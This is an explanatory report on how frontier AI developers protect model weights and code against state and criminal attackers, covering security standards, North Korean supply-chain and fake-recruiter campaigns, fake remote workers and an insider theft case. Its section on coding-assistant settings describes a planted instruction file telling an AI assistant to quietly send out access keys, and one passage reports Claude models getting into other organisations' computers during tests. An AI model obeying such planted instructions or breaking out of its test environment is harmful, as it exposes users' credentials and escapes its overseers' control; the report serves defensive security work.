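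Anthropic's risk report from August 2026 describes a similar limit, according to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). The company says its protections cover criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state attackers who combine several new zero-days. It said that no frontier AI developer, itself included, currently protected against those attackers. Anthropic's admission about its own defences is credible because it goes against the company's interest. Its claim about competitors is weaker evidence, since it is unlikely to have seen their systems in detail.

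It is unclear whether the 2025 standard covers North Korean groups. A fake job applicant sent by the government seems to be a state-compromised insider, which would put him outside the standard. But he may not be sophisticated, and he does not need a zero-day if the company has given him a password. The company's defences can still hinder attackers outside the standard. Two-party approval, for example, restricts a North Korean employee as much as any other employee.

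ai.rud.is also relays Anthropic's reasons for expecting the problem to get harder. The company keeps adding computing power from providers whose security varies. AI is improving faster than defences, so capable attackers are becoming more common. And as the company makes it harder to obtain unrestricted answers or copy a model through its public interface, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive.

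Anthropic recommends much stronger security for the industry as a whole than it promises to adopt on its own. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that can replace scarce specialists in developing new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that can largely automate AI research. For the first kind of model, Anthropic itself plans to maintain protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For the second, it promises ambitious security research and thorough records of its AI development, but does not commit to reaching SL4 on its own.

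In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time, had not reached either threshold. If Anthropic later judged that a model had crossed one, it would be committed to less than it recommends for everyone.

Within months of Anthropic's first policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks that Anthropic described as broadly similar. Two companies can both require stronger security for more dangerous models but prepare for different attackers, so similar frameworks do not guarantee equal protection.

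### Preparing for SL5

In March 2025 a non-profit group, the SL5 Task Force, started work on making SL5, the highest security level, achievable. Lisa Thiergart, who helps lead it, described it in *Security* as an effort by about 40 people to let US AI companies deploy SL5 within three years (Thiergart, 2025). By March 2026 it had a technical group of about 100, including government specialists and security engineers from frontier AI developers.

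That month the group published a preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. It therefore concentrated on work that takes years, such as constructing buildings and developing chips. The acknowledgements name OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former security chief of Google DeepMind, but according to the draft, those named do not necessarily endorse all of it.

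The draft is mainly for a developer close to automating its own AI research. Such a company might earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, which would make it easier to take the model off the internet. Researchers would work on a network with no outside connections. The model's weights would be kept in smaller isolated areas of that network, called weight enclaves. Each enclave would be within a single building and would run only code that the company had tested and signed. Staff would have to move large amounts of data between enclaves by carrying it on encrypted physical media.

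This could make it impractical to train one model across several distant data centres, which normally exchange large amounts of data throughout training. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether any long-distance link can be secure enough against the strongest states, even with several encryption devices in a row.

The buildings would follow parts of the US government's rules for rooms where officials handle highly sensitive intelligence. They would have shielding to keep radio signals from leaking out and double-door entrances to stop one person following another inside. The company would sort staff into five tiers, with deeper checks and closer monitoring at each step up. Only staff in the highest tier could enter the most sensitive areas without an escort, and two people would have to be present.

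Some of the equipment does not exist yet. The group wants AI chips that protect a model even if an attacker has taken over the rest of the computer or is physically attacking the chip. It found that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depended on the computer's main processor for part of this protection, and that commercial designs did not cover physical attacks. Chipmakers need years to add such features, so developers would have to ask for them early.

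Closing other gaps may require government help or a scientific advance. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet its employees well enough without government help. They also want developers to screen all incoming data for material designed to corrupt a model, but say current screening does not work well enough against sophisticated attackers.

MATS, a research programme that lists a member of the SL5 team, says the team has since begun building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier AI developers. In related government work, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published draft security recommendations for AI data centres in 2026. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) linked these to the Trump administration's call for standards for high-security sites. IFP, a US policy institute, has proposed that the NSA and other agencies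 help companies find flaws in their software, because the largest codebases at AI developers can contain billions of lines.

### What stronger security costs

The lower levels require relatively little extra work, because any careful technology company already does much of it. From SL4 up, security begins to change how people do research. Under RAND's SL5, for example, engineers might have to leave a broken service offline because they aren't allowed to connect an outside device to the isolated network to find the fault. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to interfere with research even more when it protects algorithmic secrets, since this could mean restricting researchers' travel and what they may tell each other.

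The cost of idle machines can also discourage a company from containing an intruder. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, noted that lost computing time complicates decisions about containment and recovery after an attack. A security team may have to argue for stopping a very expensive training run when it only suspects a break-in.

Anthropic accepted some of these trade-offs in 2026. In April its security team began a company-wide effort to harden its defences because the team had decided that the company's exposure was growing faster than its protection. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and paused most new product features. Some researchers also left model training to work on safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict conditions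 before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. The company also delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for a new base model by more than a month to protect the model's weights.

Anthropic says the effort left fewer accounts with permanent access to systems holding weights or customer data, among other improvements. It has not published a test showing how much harder theft has become, so outsiders know more about what the effort required than about how much it improved security.

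In August 2026 OpenAI paused the work on its GPT-6 Astra model that did not meet new security requirements. Anthropic announced the same month that it had temporarily stopped some hacking tests and, for several weeks, some higher-risk training, because Claude models had got into other organisations' computers during tests. That is a different problem from theft, but some defences help with both. For example, blocking unexpected outgoing connections can stop a model from breaking out and a thief from copying data.

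### Whether to train a model that nobody can protect

Some people argue that a developer should not train a model until it can protect that model from the attackers likely to want it. The theft of a model's weights cannot be undone, and much of the harm could fall on people who had no say in the decision. Waiting until after training to improve security also leaves the model underprotected for a time, because a company cannot quickly put up a shielded building or redesign a chip once it discovers how dangerous its model is.

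A firm rule would also strengthen the security team's position inside the company. If training cannot start until the defences are ready, the researchers who want the new model have a reason to help finish them.

Anthropic used to accept a version of this argument. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now rejects that approach because the danger to the public depends on what all developers do. It argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, the companies with the weakest protection will set the pace, and the careful company will lose influence and the chance to do safety research on the most capable models.

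Another objection is that the rule could stop every frontier developer from training models attractive to a state with new zero-days. If no developer can withstand such a state, a company that followed the rule would have to stop training these models, perhaps for years. It would also lose a tool for improving its defences. Anthropic, for example, has used its models to look for weaknesses in its own isolated test systems since it developed Claude Mythos Preview.

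Anthropic's argument suits a company that wants to keep training, and every competitor can make it too. It is also weaker for the company in the lead. If a state's own laboratories are two years behind and the state steals the leader's model, the leader has helped it catch up, however careful the leader was in other ways. But if several companies with equally poor security are only a month or two behind the leader, a pause by the leader alone may delay the theft of a similar model by little more than that. The case for pausing alone therefore depends largely on how far ahead the company is and how well its closest competitors protect their models.

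A developer could also train a model but keep it on isolated systems until the defences are good enough to offer it to customers. This would avoid making the many copies of the weights that a public service needs. But it would not protect the weights during training or prevent theft by employees with access to them.

Anthropic says it will aim to follow its industry-wide recommendations, including those on security, when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. This condition would remove the disadvantage of acting alone, but Anthropic would need reliable evidence about its competitors' defences, which companies usually keep secret.

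## Protecting developers' computers and software from North Korean groups

North Korean hackers often get into a company through the people who write its software. A programmer's computer holds source code and access tokens and constantly runs code written by strangers, because programmers build modern software largely from free components. Most known victims are cryptocurrency companies or programmers who own cryptocurrency. But in March 2026, malware from a suspected North Korean group also ran in the system OpenAI used to sign its Mac applications.

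### The groups and their names

These are the North Korean groups that matter most to a software company, under names that partly overlap.

| Name | Reported ties | Known for |
|---|---|---|
| Lazarus Group | Part of the North Korean state | Theft, spying and sabotage |
| TraderTraitor | An FBI name for activity usually placed within Lazarus | The largest cryptocurrency thefts |
| UNC1069 | A Google name; also called CryptoCore or MASAN | Theft for money, and the poisoned axios package |
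| MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE | A Google name; probably the same group as UNC1069 | Altering the settings of AI coding assistants |
| Famous Chollima | Linked to Lazarus in some accounts | Taking remote jobs under false identities |
| HexagonalRodent | Probably an offshoot of Famous Chollima | Infecting programmers through fake coding tests |
| Kimsuky | Under US sanctions since 2023 | Gathering intelligence |

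Lazarus is the broadest name used for North Korean hacking groups. According to Financial Express' *What is TraderTraitor?* (2026), the US Treasury suggested in 2019 that the North Korean government had created Lazarus as early as 2007. The Treasury listed armed forces, banks, manufacturers, publishers and shipping companies among the group's targets. An 11-country team that monitors sanctions on North Korea describes TraderTraitor as a cryptocurrency-theft unit that began under the country's spy agency.

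The boundaries between the other groups are less clear. Cyber Magazine's *GTIG* lists CryptoCore and MASAN as other names for UNC1069. Bureau of AI's *Suspected North Korean hackers rigged victims' Anthropic Claude Code* (2026), an entry in an online catalogue of AI incidents, adds MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE. This is second-hand evidence, but both names refer to hackers who target cryptocurrency.

Contagious Interview, a campaign of fake job interviews, is also hard to attribute to a single group. TechRadar's *FBI confirms it thinks North Korean hackers hit Binance* (2026) describes it as a Lazarus operation, while Security Risk Advisors' *TIGR Threat Watch* links it to Famous Chollima. The security firm Expel found that several North Korean groups share the same malware, according to Help Net Security's *With AI’s help, North Korean hackers stumbled into a near-undetectable attack*. A company that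 can defend against one of these groups is therefore partly prepared for the others.

### Why money comes first

On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Two days later the FBI blamed the North Korean group TraderTraitor, which it had also blamed for stealing $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. The cryptocurrency-tracing firms TRM Labs and Chainalysis had blamed the group within a day of the attack, according to Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026).

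*North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg interview in which Ari Redbord of TRM Labs said North Korea stole roughly as much from Binance in one evening as it had stolen in the previous six years combined. The theft was almost eight times the highest figure RAND cited for the country's yearly cyber spending, though that figure is unverified. Binance's partners froze close to $3 billion within a day, but the rest would still cover about four years of spending at that rate.

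A group that can steal this much from an exchange has little financial reason to spend months stealing an AI model. The exchange theft also weakens the assumption that North Korea could never afford an OC5 operation, though money alone can't quickly produce the specialists such an operation needs.

The attribution to North Korea is well supported but open to dispute. The FBI published 628 cryptocurrency addresses linked to the theft, so outsiders can follow the money, although an address does not reveal who controls it. The FBI did not name any individuals or publicly establish how the hackers got in, as IBTimes UK's *Who Is TraderTraitor?* (2026) pointed out. President Trump told reporters "We don't know if it's North Korea", according to Yeni Şafak's *FBI* (2026). North Korea has long denied stealing money through hacking.

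In a preliminary account, Binance said that the attacker may have started from the laptop of a DevOps engineer, someone who looks after the systems that build and run a company's software, and from there reached a service that submits withdrawals. Binance later found other possible points of entry, but no evidence that anyone had leaked the private keys to its wallets. If that account is correct, the thieves didn't need the keys, because they controlled a system that already had permission to move the money. An AI developer could lose model weights in the same way, even if it locks up the keys that decrypt them, because an intruder on the right engineer's laptop might be able to use a service that routinely decrypts the weights.

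### Coding tests from fake recruiters

HexagonalRodent approaches programmers on LinkedIn with job offers, or advertises jobs at fake companies with convincing websites. Applicants receive a folder of code as a test. If they open it in VS Code, a popular code editor, malware can start before they choose to run anything, because the editor can automatically run set-up tasks stored with a project. The group also hides a back door in the test code itself to target people who use another editor or have turned those tasks off.

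Expel calculated from the group's own data that the group had infected 2,726 programmers' systems and copied 26,584 cryptocurrency wallets. The wallets held about $12 million, but nobody knows how much of that the group took.

HexagonalRodent steals from individuals and doesn't try to move deeper into their employers' networks. Other North Korean groups use fake recruiters to attack companies. MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE gave its recruiters AI-generated photographs, which Google recognised from an invisible watermark. The recruiters sent their targets to fake meeting sites and persuaded them to run "diagnostic" scripts, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). Another group, UNC2970, used Google's Gemini model to look up technical jobs and salaries while profiling major security and defence companies, according to The Hacker News (2026). These details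 would help the group write a believable job offer.

Federico Charosky of the security firm Quorum Cyber told Bloomberg that fake interviews are a common way to reach engineers at cryptocurrency exchanges. Nobody has confirmed that this happened at Binance.

The best defence is to run unfamiliar code on a separate machine, where any malware that runs will find little worth stealing. This can be a spare laptop or a virtual machine (a simulated computer that the user deletes afterwards). It should have no company passwords or access tokens and no connection to internal systems. AI researchers have reason to use such machines for more than job tests, because they often try out code and models published by strangers.

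This works only if people use the separate machine. An engineer who is secretly looking for another job is unlikely to ask the security team for one, and may open the test on a work laptop or a home computer. A company can't monitor its employees' home computers, but it can block devices it doesn't manage from signing in to its systems. A virtual machine protects much less if the user shares folders with it or signs in to a work account from inside it.

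Security software alone offers weak protection. HexagonalRodent writes its malware in NodeJS and Python, which programmers run all day, and disguises it with a commercial tool that legitimate companies use to protect their code. *Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) describes a task file from a "coding challenge" that downloaded hidden code as soon as someone opened the project. Someone submitted the file to VirusTotal, a Google service that checks files with many security products, and for several days none of those products flagged it. The downloaded code closely resembled code used in campaigns that investigators often attribute to North Korea.

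AI models have done better. Expel found that frontier models could often spot the back doors easily. Several targets asked a model to check the test and then publicly exposed the fake recruiters. Members of the group have since asked AI models to look for malware in their own tests, probably to learn how to hide it. A clean result from a model is therefore not enough reason to run a stranger's code on a work computer.

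### How the axios attack reached OpenAI

A package is ready-made software that programmers add to their own. Most JavaScript programmers download packages from a public collection called npm. Installing one package may automatically install others, so a company can easily end up running code from people it has never heard of.

Axios is one of the most popular npm packages and lets programs exchange data with web servers. In March 2026 an attacker took over a maintainer's npm account and changed its email address. On 31 March the attacker used the account to release two malicious versions, one in each of two series that together had more than 180 million downloads a week. The malicious versions were available for about three hours, from 00:21 to 03:20 UTC, according to Larsen, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package*.

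The attacker had added a malicious package to the list of components that axios needs, so npm installed it along with axios and ran its set-up script. The script checked whether the computer ran Windows, macOS or Linux, fetched a suitable back door and then tried to delete the evidence. The back door contacted the attacker's server every 60 seconds for instructions. It could report details of the machine, list its files and run other programs.

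Larsen and colleagues attributed the attack to UNC1069 because the back door was an updated version of one the group had used before. The attacker's server also had a connection to a private network node that UNC1069 had used. Either piece of evidence could be misleading on its own, but both implicate the same group. In a statement to The Hacker News (2026), Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, still called UNC1069 a "suspected" North Korean group.

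OpenAI used GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs on program code, to sign its Mac applications. That day the signing job downloaded and ran the poisoned version of axios, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026). The job had access to the certificate Macs use to verify that an application comes from OpenAI, and to the material needed for notarisation, Apple's approval of the software. Both covered ChatGPT Desktop, the coding tools Codex and Codex CLI, and the Atlas browser.

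OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not copied the certificate, partly because of when the malware ran and when the job loaded the certificate. It replaced the certificate anyway. It also hired an outside forensics firm, released newly signed versions of its applications and worked with Apple to stop anyone from notarising new software with the old certificate. OpenAI then checked everything it had notarised with the old certificate and found nothing unexpected.

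OpenAI gave users until 8 May to update before it would cancel the old certificate, because cancelling it straight away could have made Macs refuse to install genuine copies of its applications or open them for the first time. Until then, Macs would by default have blocked a fake application signed with the old certificate, because it would have lacked notarisation, but a user could have overridden the block. OpenAI said it would cancel the certificate sooner if it saw any misuse.

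OpenAI blamed its own configuration for letting the malicious package in, which makes its account more believable. But outsiders can't check OpenAI's conclusion that the malware probably didn't obtain the certificate.

The incident doesn't show that North Korea was targeting OpenAI, because the malware went to everyone who installed those versions. Hultquist also said that North Korean hackers had historically used supply-chain attacks to steal cryptocurrency. But the back door reported the name of each machine it infected, so the attackers could have learned whose system they had entered and decided what to do next.

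### The TanStack attack six weeks later

On 11 May 2026, three days after OpenAI's deadline for Mac users, an attacker compromised TanStack, a family of software packages for building websites. The attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in about six minutes, according to *CVE-2026-45321*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database.

This time the attacker became able to publish packages under TanStack's own identity without taking over anyone's account. Anyone could propose code changes to TanStack, and a badly configured automated job ran the attacker's proposed change with more permissions than a stranger's code should have. The attacker used those permissions to plant tampered files in a temporary store that TanStack's release system later used. The files then copied a short-lived publishing token from the release system's memory.

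Investigators attribute the attack to the criminal group TeamPCP. *OpenAI hit by supply chain attack linked to malicious TanStack packages* (Paganini, 2026) describes the attack as part of a wave of self-spreading malware from the group. Larsen and colleagues, who call the group UNC6780, had already distinguished it from UNC1069 in March and had linked its poisoned packages to later extortion. Grafana Labs, another victim of the TanStack attack, treated its case as a ransom incident, which also fits a criminal motive.

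The criminals got more from OpenAI than the suspected North Korean group is known to have. Their malware infected two employees' computers and used the employees' access to reach some of the company's internal code repositories. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) confirmed that the malware had copied a limited number of credentials, but said the company had found no sign that anyone had used them or that other code or information was affected. The repositories held signing certificates for OpenAI's Windows, Mac, iPhone and Android applications, so the company had to replace all the certificates, and Mac users had to update their applications again by 12 June.

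OpenAI had begun introducing stronger controls after the axios attack, but they hadn't yet reached those two computers. OpenAI said the controls would have prevented the download. Any large company needs time to change the settings on thousands of machines, but it can reduce the risk by starting with the people and systems that can reach signing certificates and other valuable credentials.

### What package controls can stop

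A company can pin a package so that its computers install only one exact version that it has already accepted. OpenAI's signing job instead used a ready-made step identified by a floating tag, a version label that its owner can move to different code at any time. OpenAI said the job should have used a commit hash, a fingerprint calculated from the code, which always refers to the same version. Pinning has to cover the packages that other packages bring in, because the axios attacker put the malware in one of those. However, a pinned version keeps any flaws it has until someone updates it, and an update made at the wrong moment can still bring in a poisoned release.

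A waiting period makes that bad timing less likely. The company's computers ignore a new version until it has been public for a set time, such as a day or a week. OpenAI's signing job had no such setting. A one-day wait would have kept out the poisoned version of axios, which was available for only three hours. It would also have kept out the poisoned TanStack files, since an outside researcher noticed that attack within 26 minutes and npm removed the files that evening, according to Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack*.

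Waiting to install updates helps only if someone else finds the malware in the meantime, so it does little against malware that stays inactive for a month. It also delays genuine security fixes, which is becoming more dangerous. In November 2026 Google described a server on which AI agents compared web applications before and after a patch, worked out the flaw and attacked it without human help. A company therefore needs a quick way to review and install urgent fixes before the waiting period ends.

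Neither measure helps much when the attackers publish their own package. The security firm Socket found 26 malicious npm packages that Famous Chollima had published over two days in February 2026. A programmer who chose one of these for a new project, pinned it and waited a week could still install malware. A large developer can instead keep an internal collection of approved packages and block its computers from downloading directly from npm, though someone then has to check each addition.

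Developers can also remove long-lived secrets from build systems, which automatically turn source code into finished software. Many of these systems store a password or key that works for months, so malware that copies it once can use it repeatedly. A safer system requests a short-lived token for each job. TanStack had made this change and required its maintainers to use two-factor sign-in before it was attacked, according to CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack*. The attacker got around both measures by stealing the token while a job was running.

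Short-lived tokens are still useful because they give a thief much less time to use them. But developers should also separate the job that signs or publishes software from any job that runs outsiders' code or downloads new packages. A company can keep its signing key in a hardware security module and have build systems send files to the module to be signed. An intruder could then get malware signed only while he controlled the build system, because he couldn't copy the key. OpenAI's experience in May shows why this matters, since two employees' access was enough to reach repositories containing certificates for four kinds of device.

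Some defenders also check a package's provenance, a signed record of where and how it was built. CybelAngel called the TanStack attack the first documented case of malicious npm packages with valid provenance. The records were correct because TanStack's real release system had published the packages. As Adventures in Nodeland explained, provenance identifies the publisher but can't show whether someone else was in control of the release system.

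### Altered settings for coding assistants

An AI coding assistant reads and edits a project's files and runs commands for a programmer. It also applies settings from files stored in the project, so anyone who can change those files may be able to run commands on the programmer's computer.

In November 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported a rise in attacks that use AI tools to do much of the work. In one case, MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE broke into several cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe. The group tricked employees with its fake recruiters, got into internal code repositories and altered the settings for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. When a programmer next started Claude Code in one of those repositories, it automatically downloaded a back door.

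Claude Code lets a project specify commands to run when it starts, so the group didn't have to break into Anthropic or fool the Claude model. Programmers share repositories with their colleagues, so one altered file could infect a whole team's computers. The group also created new access tokens for GitHub, the site where many companies keep their code, and named them after Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Google said this helped disguise the group's movements, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*. A security team might well mistake a token with that name for part of an approved tool.

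None of the victims Google described was an AI developer, but the method would probably work against one, since these companies make coding assistants and their engineers presumably use them heavily.

Settings files can do harm without installing malware. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra found some that connected Claude Code to an unknown company's server instead of Anthropic's. The assistant would have appeared to work normally while sending that server prompts, source code and possibly credentials. They also found a file of plain-English instructions telling an assistant to send out access keys as "maintenance" without mentioning it to the user. That file had circulated for nearly two months without any security product detecting it.

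Security Risk Advisors recommends reviewing such files as carefully as code. It also recommends keeping Claude Code updated, because Anthropic has fixed flaws in how the tool handled these files. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra suggest that companies decide which assistant files a repository may contain and check every change before it takes effect. They also advise giving an assistant access only to the files and services it needs, which would limit the damage if a malicious setting got through.

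Reviewers can catch a malicious change only if they understand what it does. They should question a line that starts an unknown program, but they could easily miss a few sentences of misleading instructions among hundreds of harmless ones. Google recommends its own AI product for finding such instructions. It has a commercial interest in this advice, but its examples do show that conventional scanners miss a lot. The rules also have to apply to people with valid credentials. MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE was already inside its victims' repositories, and requiring a second person to approve each change would hinder it only if it couldn't use a stolen account to give that approval. A company could go further by making its machines ignore commands in project settings unless a central team had approved them.

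### Whether a North Korean group would want model weights

There is no confirmed case of a North Korean group trying to steal a frontier model's weights, so what such a group might do with them has to be inferred from its aims and resources.

A North Korean group that stole model weights could try to sell them, but buyers would have to trust a thief who could sell the same file to someone else. Access to AI models is much easier to sell. According to Google's November report, criminals break into companies' cloud accounts and resell access to AI models for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens. The victims' bills sometimes passed $100,000 in a day. Google didn't attribute this trade to North Korea, but it gives any group that wants money a reason to steal credentials before trying to steal weights.

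Extortion would be easier than a sale, because the group would need only a copy and a believable threat to publish it. It would not need any AI chips. A public release could do great harm, so the developer would have a strong motive to pay, but it could not know whether the thieves had deleted every copy. A US company would also risk breaking sanctions by paying North Korea.

North Korea might also want a model for its own use. According to The Insider, the South Korean security firm Genians found that Kimsuky had set up programs for running freely available AI models on its own computers, including Ollama, GPT4All and Msty. Genians also found speech-to-text software and tools for building AI agents, and concluded that the group was preparing to use AI to write malware, analyse data and automate attacks.

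*THE OFFLINE TURN*, a blog post by cyberwarrior76, describes a query that researchers reconstructed, which asked a model to search a collection of documents for passwords and the recovery phrases of cryptocurrency wallets. The post argues that the North Korean group Kimsuky avoids AI companies' account bans and usage logs by running models offline. Stolen frontier weights would let the group do the same with a far more capable model.

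Kimsuky's tools are evidence that the group is interested in AI, but not that it could run a frontier model. People commonly use programs like Ollama to run small models on ordinary computers, whereas a frontier model needs servers full of specialised chips. After the Binance theft, North Korea could probably afford such servers, but sanctions and export controls make them hard to obtain. It might rent computing power abroad under a false name, but the provider might notice. A free model would probably be good enough for writing deceptive messages or sorting stolen files.

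Extortion therefore looks like the most plausible reason for a North Korean group to steal weights, and using them for its own purposes looks like the least plausible. Both seem less likely than a search for credentials and cryptocurrency. But an intruder who came for credentials could find that they also give access to the company's models and decide to steal the weights, so a developer can't relax its protection of them just because the group in its network usually steals money.

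## Screening applicants and guarding against insiders

A North Korean group can get into a company without malware if one of its members is hired there, because the company then gives him a laptop, an account and a reason to be on its network. Careful hiring can stop some of these false applicants, but it can't identify a genuine employee who will decide years later to copy files for his own business. Developers therefore also need a way to notice when someone they trust starts taking files.

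### How the remote-worker scheme works

The scheme starts when a worker forges identity documents or uses those of a real person, who may have lent them or may know nothing about it. The Hacker News' *North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales* (2026) describes a network of skilled workers, inside and outside North Korea, who get remote jobs this way at companies around the world. They connect through proxies and virtual private networks (VPNs), which make their internet traffic appear to come from somewhere else.

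AI has made job interviews easier to fake. A chatbot can suggest answers while the interviewer is still talking, and other programs can change an applicant's face or voice during a video call. Many of these workers can do the job, so they may need AI more for language and disguise than for technical questions.

After getting the job, the worker needs the employer's laptop to be in the country where he claims to live. He gives the employer the address of a helper there, who keeps the laptop running, often next to laptops from other companies in what investigators call a laptop farm. The helper plugs in a small device that sends the screen image to the worker over the internet and relays his typing and mouse movements to the laptop. The employer sees the laptop connect from where the employee said he would be.

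The worker then often does the assigned work. Huntress, a security firm that has investigated several cases, says this makes such workers unusually hard to detect, since they haven't broken into anything. Their wages help pay for North Korea's nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles.

Some workers also steal data, as the FBI has warned. A worker who loses his job can threaten to publish what he copied unless the company pays, so the company should cut off his access before confronting him.

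Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, observed one group of these workers applying for jobs at more than 1,100 companies between late 2024 and early 2025. Most of the companies were in software and technology, staffing and consulting, or healthcare and biotechnology. The number that hired any of these workers could be far smaller, and the figure covers only one group.

Huntress has recently found suspected North Korean workers in sales, marketing and healthcare as well. A developer that screens only its engineers closely could miss a fake applicant for a sales job, who might get access to customer data.

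### What AI developers report

Anthropic said in its share-offering filing that it has been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expects this to continue (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). CBS News's account of the filing presented false applicants only as something that could happen.

The statement describes something that has already happened, whereas most of such a filing covers possible risks, and a company has little reason to make such a claim if it isn't true. It is therefore good evidence that people have tried, but it doesn't show whether they were North Korean or whether Anthropic hired any of them.

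OpenAI gave the Financial Times a more general statement, which Constantin also quotes. The company said it took protecting its technology, data and people seriously and considered this a matter of national importance.

Anthropic also warns in its filing that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure employees after they are hired, which identity checks on applicants cannot prevent.

### Checks before and after hiring

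Huntress recommends that companies search for applicants online, confirm their past jobs and run a background check before making an offer. In August 2026, Huntress investigated a sales and marketing employee who had started 13 days earlier. The employee appeared to have stolen the identity of someone whose name, date of birth, location and photograph the police had published after an arrest, and to have substituted a different face. An online search before the hire might have turned up the original photograph. But stolen identities usually belong to real people with clean histories, which a background check will confirm.

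References are easy to fake if the company uses the contact details the applicant supplies. At the trial of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, prosecutors said he had created an email account in the name of a Google vice-president to get a reference for a start-up programme. The day before a planned phone call, he downloaded a program that changes the user's voice, according to The Wire China. Nobody has established whether the call took place. A recruiter can avoid this trick by calling the former employer's main number and asking for the referee.

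Checking identity documents in person catches edited scans and people whose faces don't match their papers. In February 2026 Huntress concluded that three employees of an Australian healthcare company were North Koreans posing as Chinese people. The company had accepted their documents when it hired them, although two of the passports looked alike and the electronic bills submitted as proof of address contained strange wording. A trained person examining the originals would have had a better chance of noticing these problems, but might still miss a helper who shows his own genuine passport and then lets someone else do the job. To catch that, a company has to compare the person who brought the passport with the one who appears in interviews and daily meetings.

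In a live interview, follow-up questions can expose someone who is reading out answers or knows little about his supposed career. But a skilled worker can pass, and video is becoming weaker evidence of who is speaking. At a financial services firm, Huntress found that a remote-control device had been connected to an employee's computer, followed days later by a video capture card. The card can feed any video into a Zoom call as if it came from a webcam. It has many legitimate uses, but Huntress became suspicious because it appeared so soon after the other device.

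The company can also require new employees to collect their laptops in person, or have a courier hand them over only at a verified address to someone with matching identification. A last-minute request to use another address warrants a phone call. Afterwards, the company can check where the laptop connects from. The workers in Australia repeatedly used the same VPN and proxy services, which helped to expose them. But a laptop in a laptop farm is already in the right country, so it may not need a VPN or proxy. The company then has to look for remote-control hardware, which is difficult to find if the laptop recognises it as an ordinary keyboard and screen.

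A developer could check an applicant's documents, hold the final interview and hand over the work laptop in a single office visit. An applicant in North Korea would have to send a stand-in who could discuss the work convincingly. Travel costs money and is hard for some honest applicants, but for a job with access to unpublished research, the expense is small compared with the possible loss.

Limiting new hires' access in their first months reduces the damage if all these checks fail. A new engineer can start on code that doesn't require access to weights, signing keys or unpublished results, and get more access as the job requires it. This gives managers and security staff time to notice problems, though it doesn't detect anyone by itself. It works badly against a patient worker who performs well, and someone who took the job for the salary has good reason to be patient. Once such a worker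 has more access, controls such as two-party approval still limit what they can do alone.

### How Linwei Ding copied Google's files

None of these identity checks would have stopped Ding, because he applied under his own name and had the qualifications he claimed. Google hired him in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres, and his job gave him permission to read the documents he later copied.

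According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded confidential files to a personal Google account from 21 May 2022 until May 2023. The files covered Google's own AI chips, its systems built around graphics chips, a custom network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. The Wire China put the total at more than 14,000 pages, of which the government said 2,425 contained trade secrets. The indictment did not accuse him of taking a trained model. The files were closer to algorithmic secrets, since they would help someone build the machines that train models.

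Ding was looking for other work at the time. In June 2022, the Beijing start-up Rongshu offered to make him chief technology officer. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to develop software for large clusters of AI chips, and in November he presented it to investors in Beijing. In one slide, he proposed to "replicate and upgrade" the platform he had worked on at Google. He did not tell Google about either company.

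Google already had many of the controls that security specialists recommend. It logged employees' activity, monitored some data transfers and restricted these documents to people who needed them. Its systems also raised an alert if someone's badge opened a door in one place while their account signed in from another. An indictment for trade secret theft tends to describe the victim's security favourably, because US law protects a secret only if its owner took reasonable steps to guard it.

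Ding got around the monitoring by pasting text and screenshots into Apple Notes on his work laptop, saving the notes as PDF files and uploading those. The software that watched for stolen documents apparently did not recognise the copies. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, issued when it first charged him in 2024, said the method had let him evade Google's data loss prevention systems.

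In December 2023 Google did notice an upload of 66 files. Some contained information about its employees, so the security team worried that Ding might be changing jobs and planning to recruit colleagues. Bradley Fuller, a senior investigator, questioned him by video on 8 December while Ding was in China. Ding said he wasn't looking for another job and signed a statement that he had deleted all the confidential material he held. Fuller closed the case.

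A colleague had meanwhile scanned Ding's badge at a Google building on three days that month, which made him appear to be at work in California. Because of those scans, a sign-in from China on one of those days should have set off Google's location alert.

Three weeks after the interview, someone told Google about Ding's presentation in Beijing. Google locked his laptop, searched its logs of his past activity and found the earlier uploads, 19 months after the first one. The organisers of the Beijing event had published Ding's biography and a description of his company almost two weeks before Fuller spoke to him.

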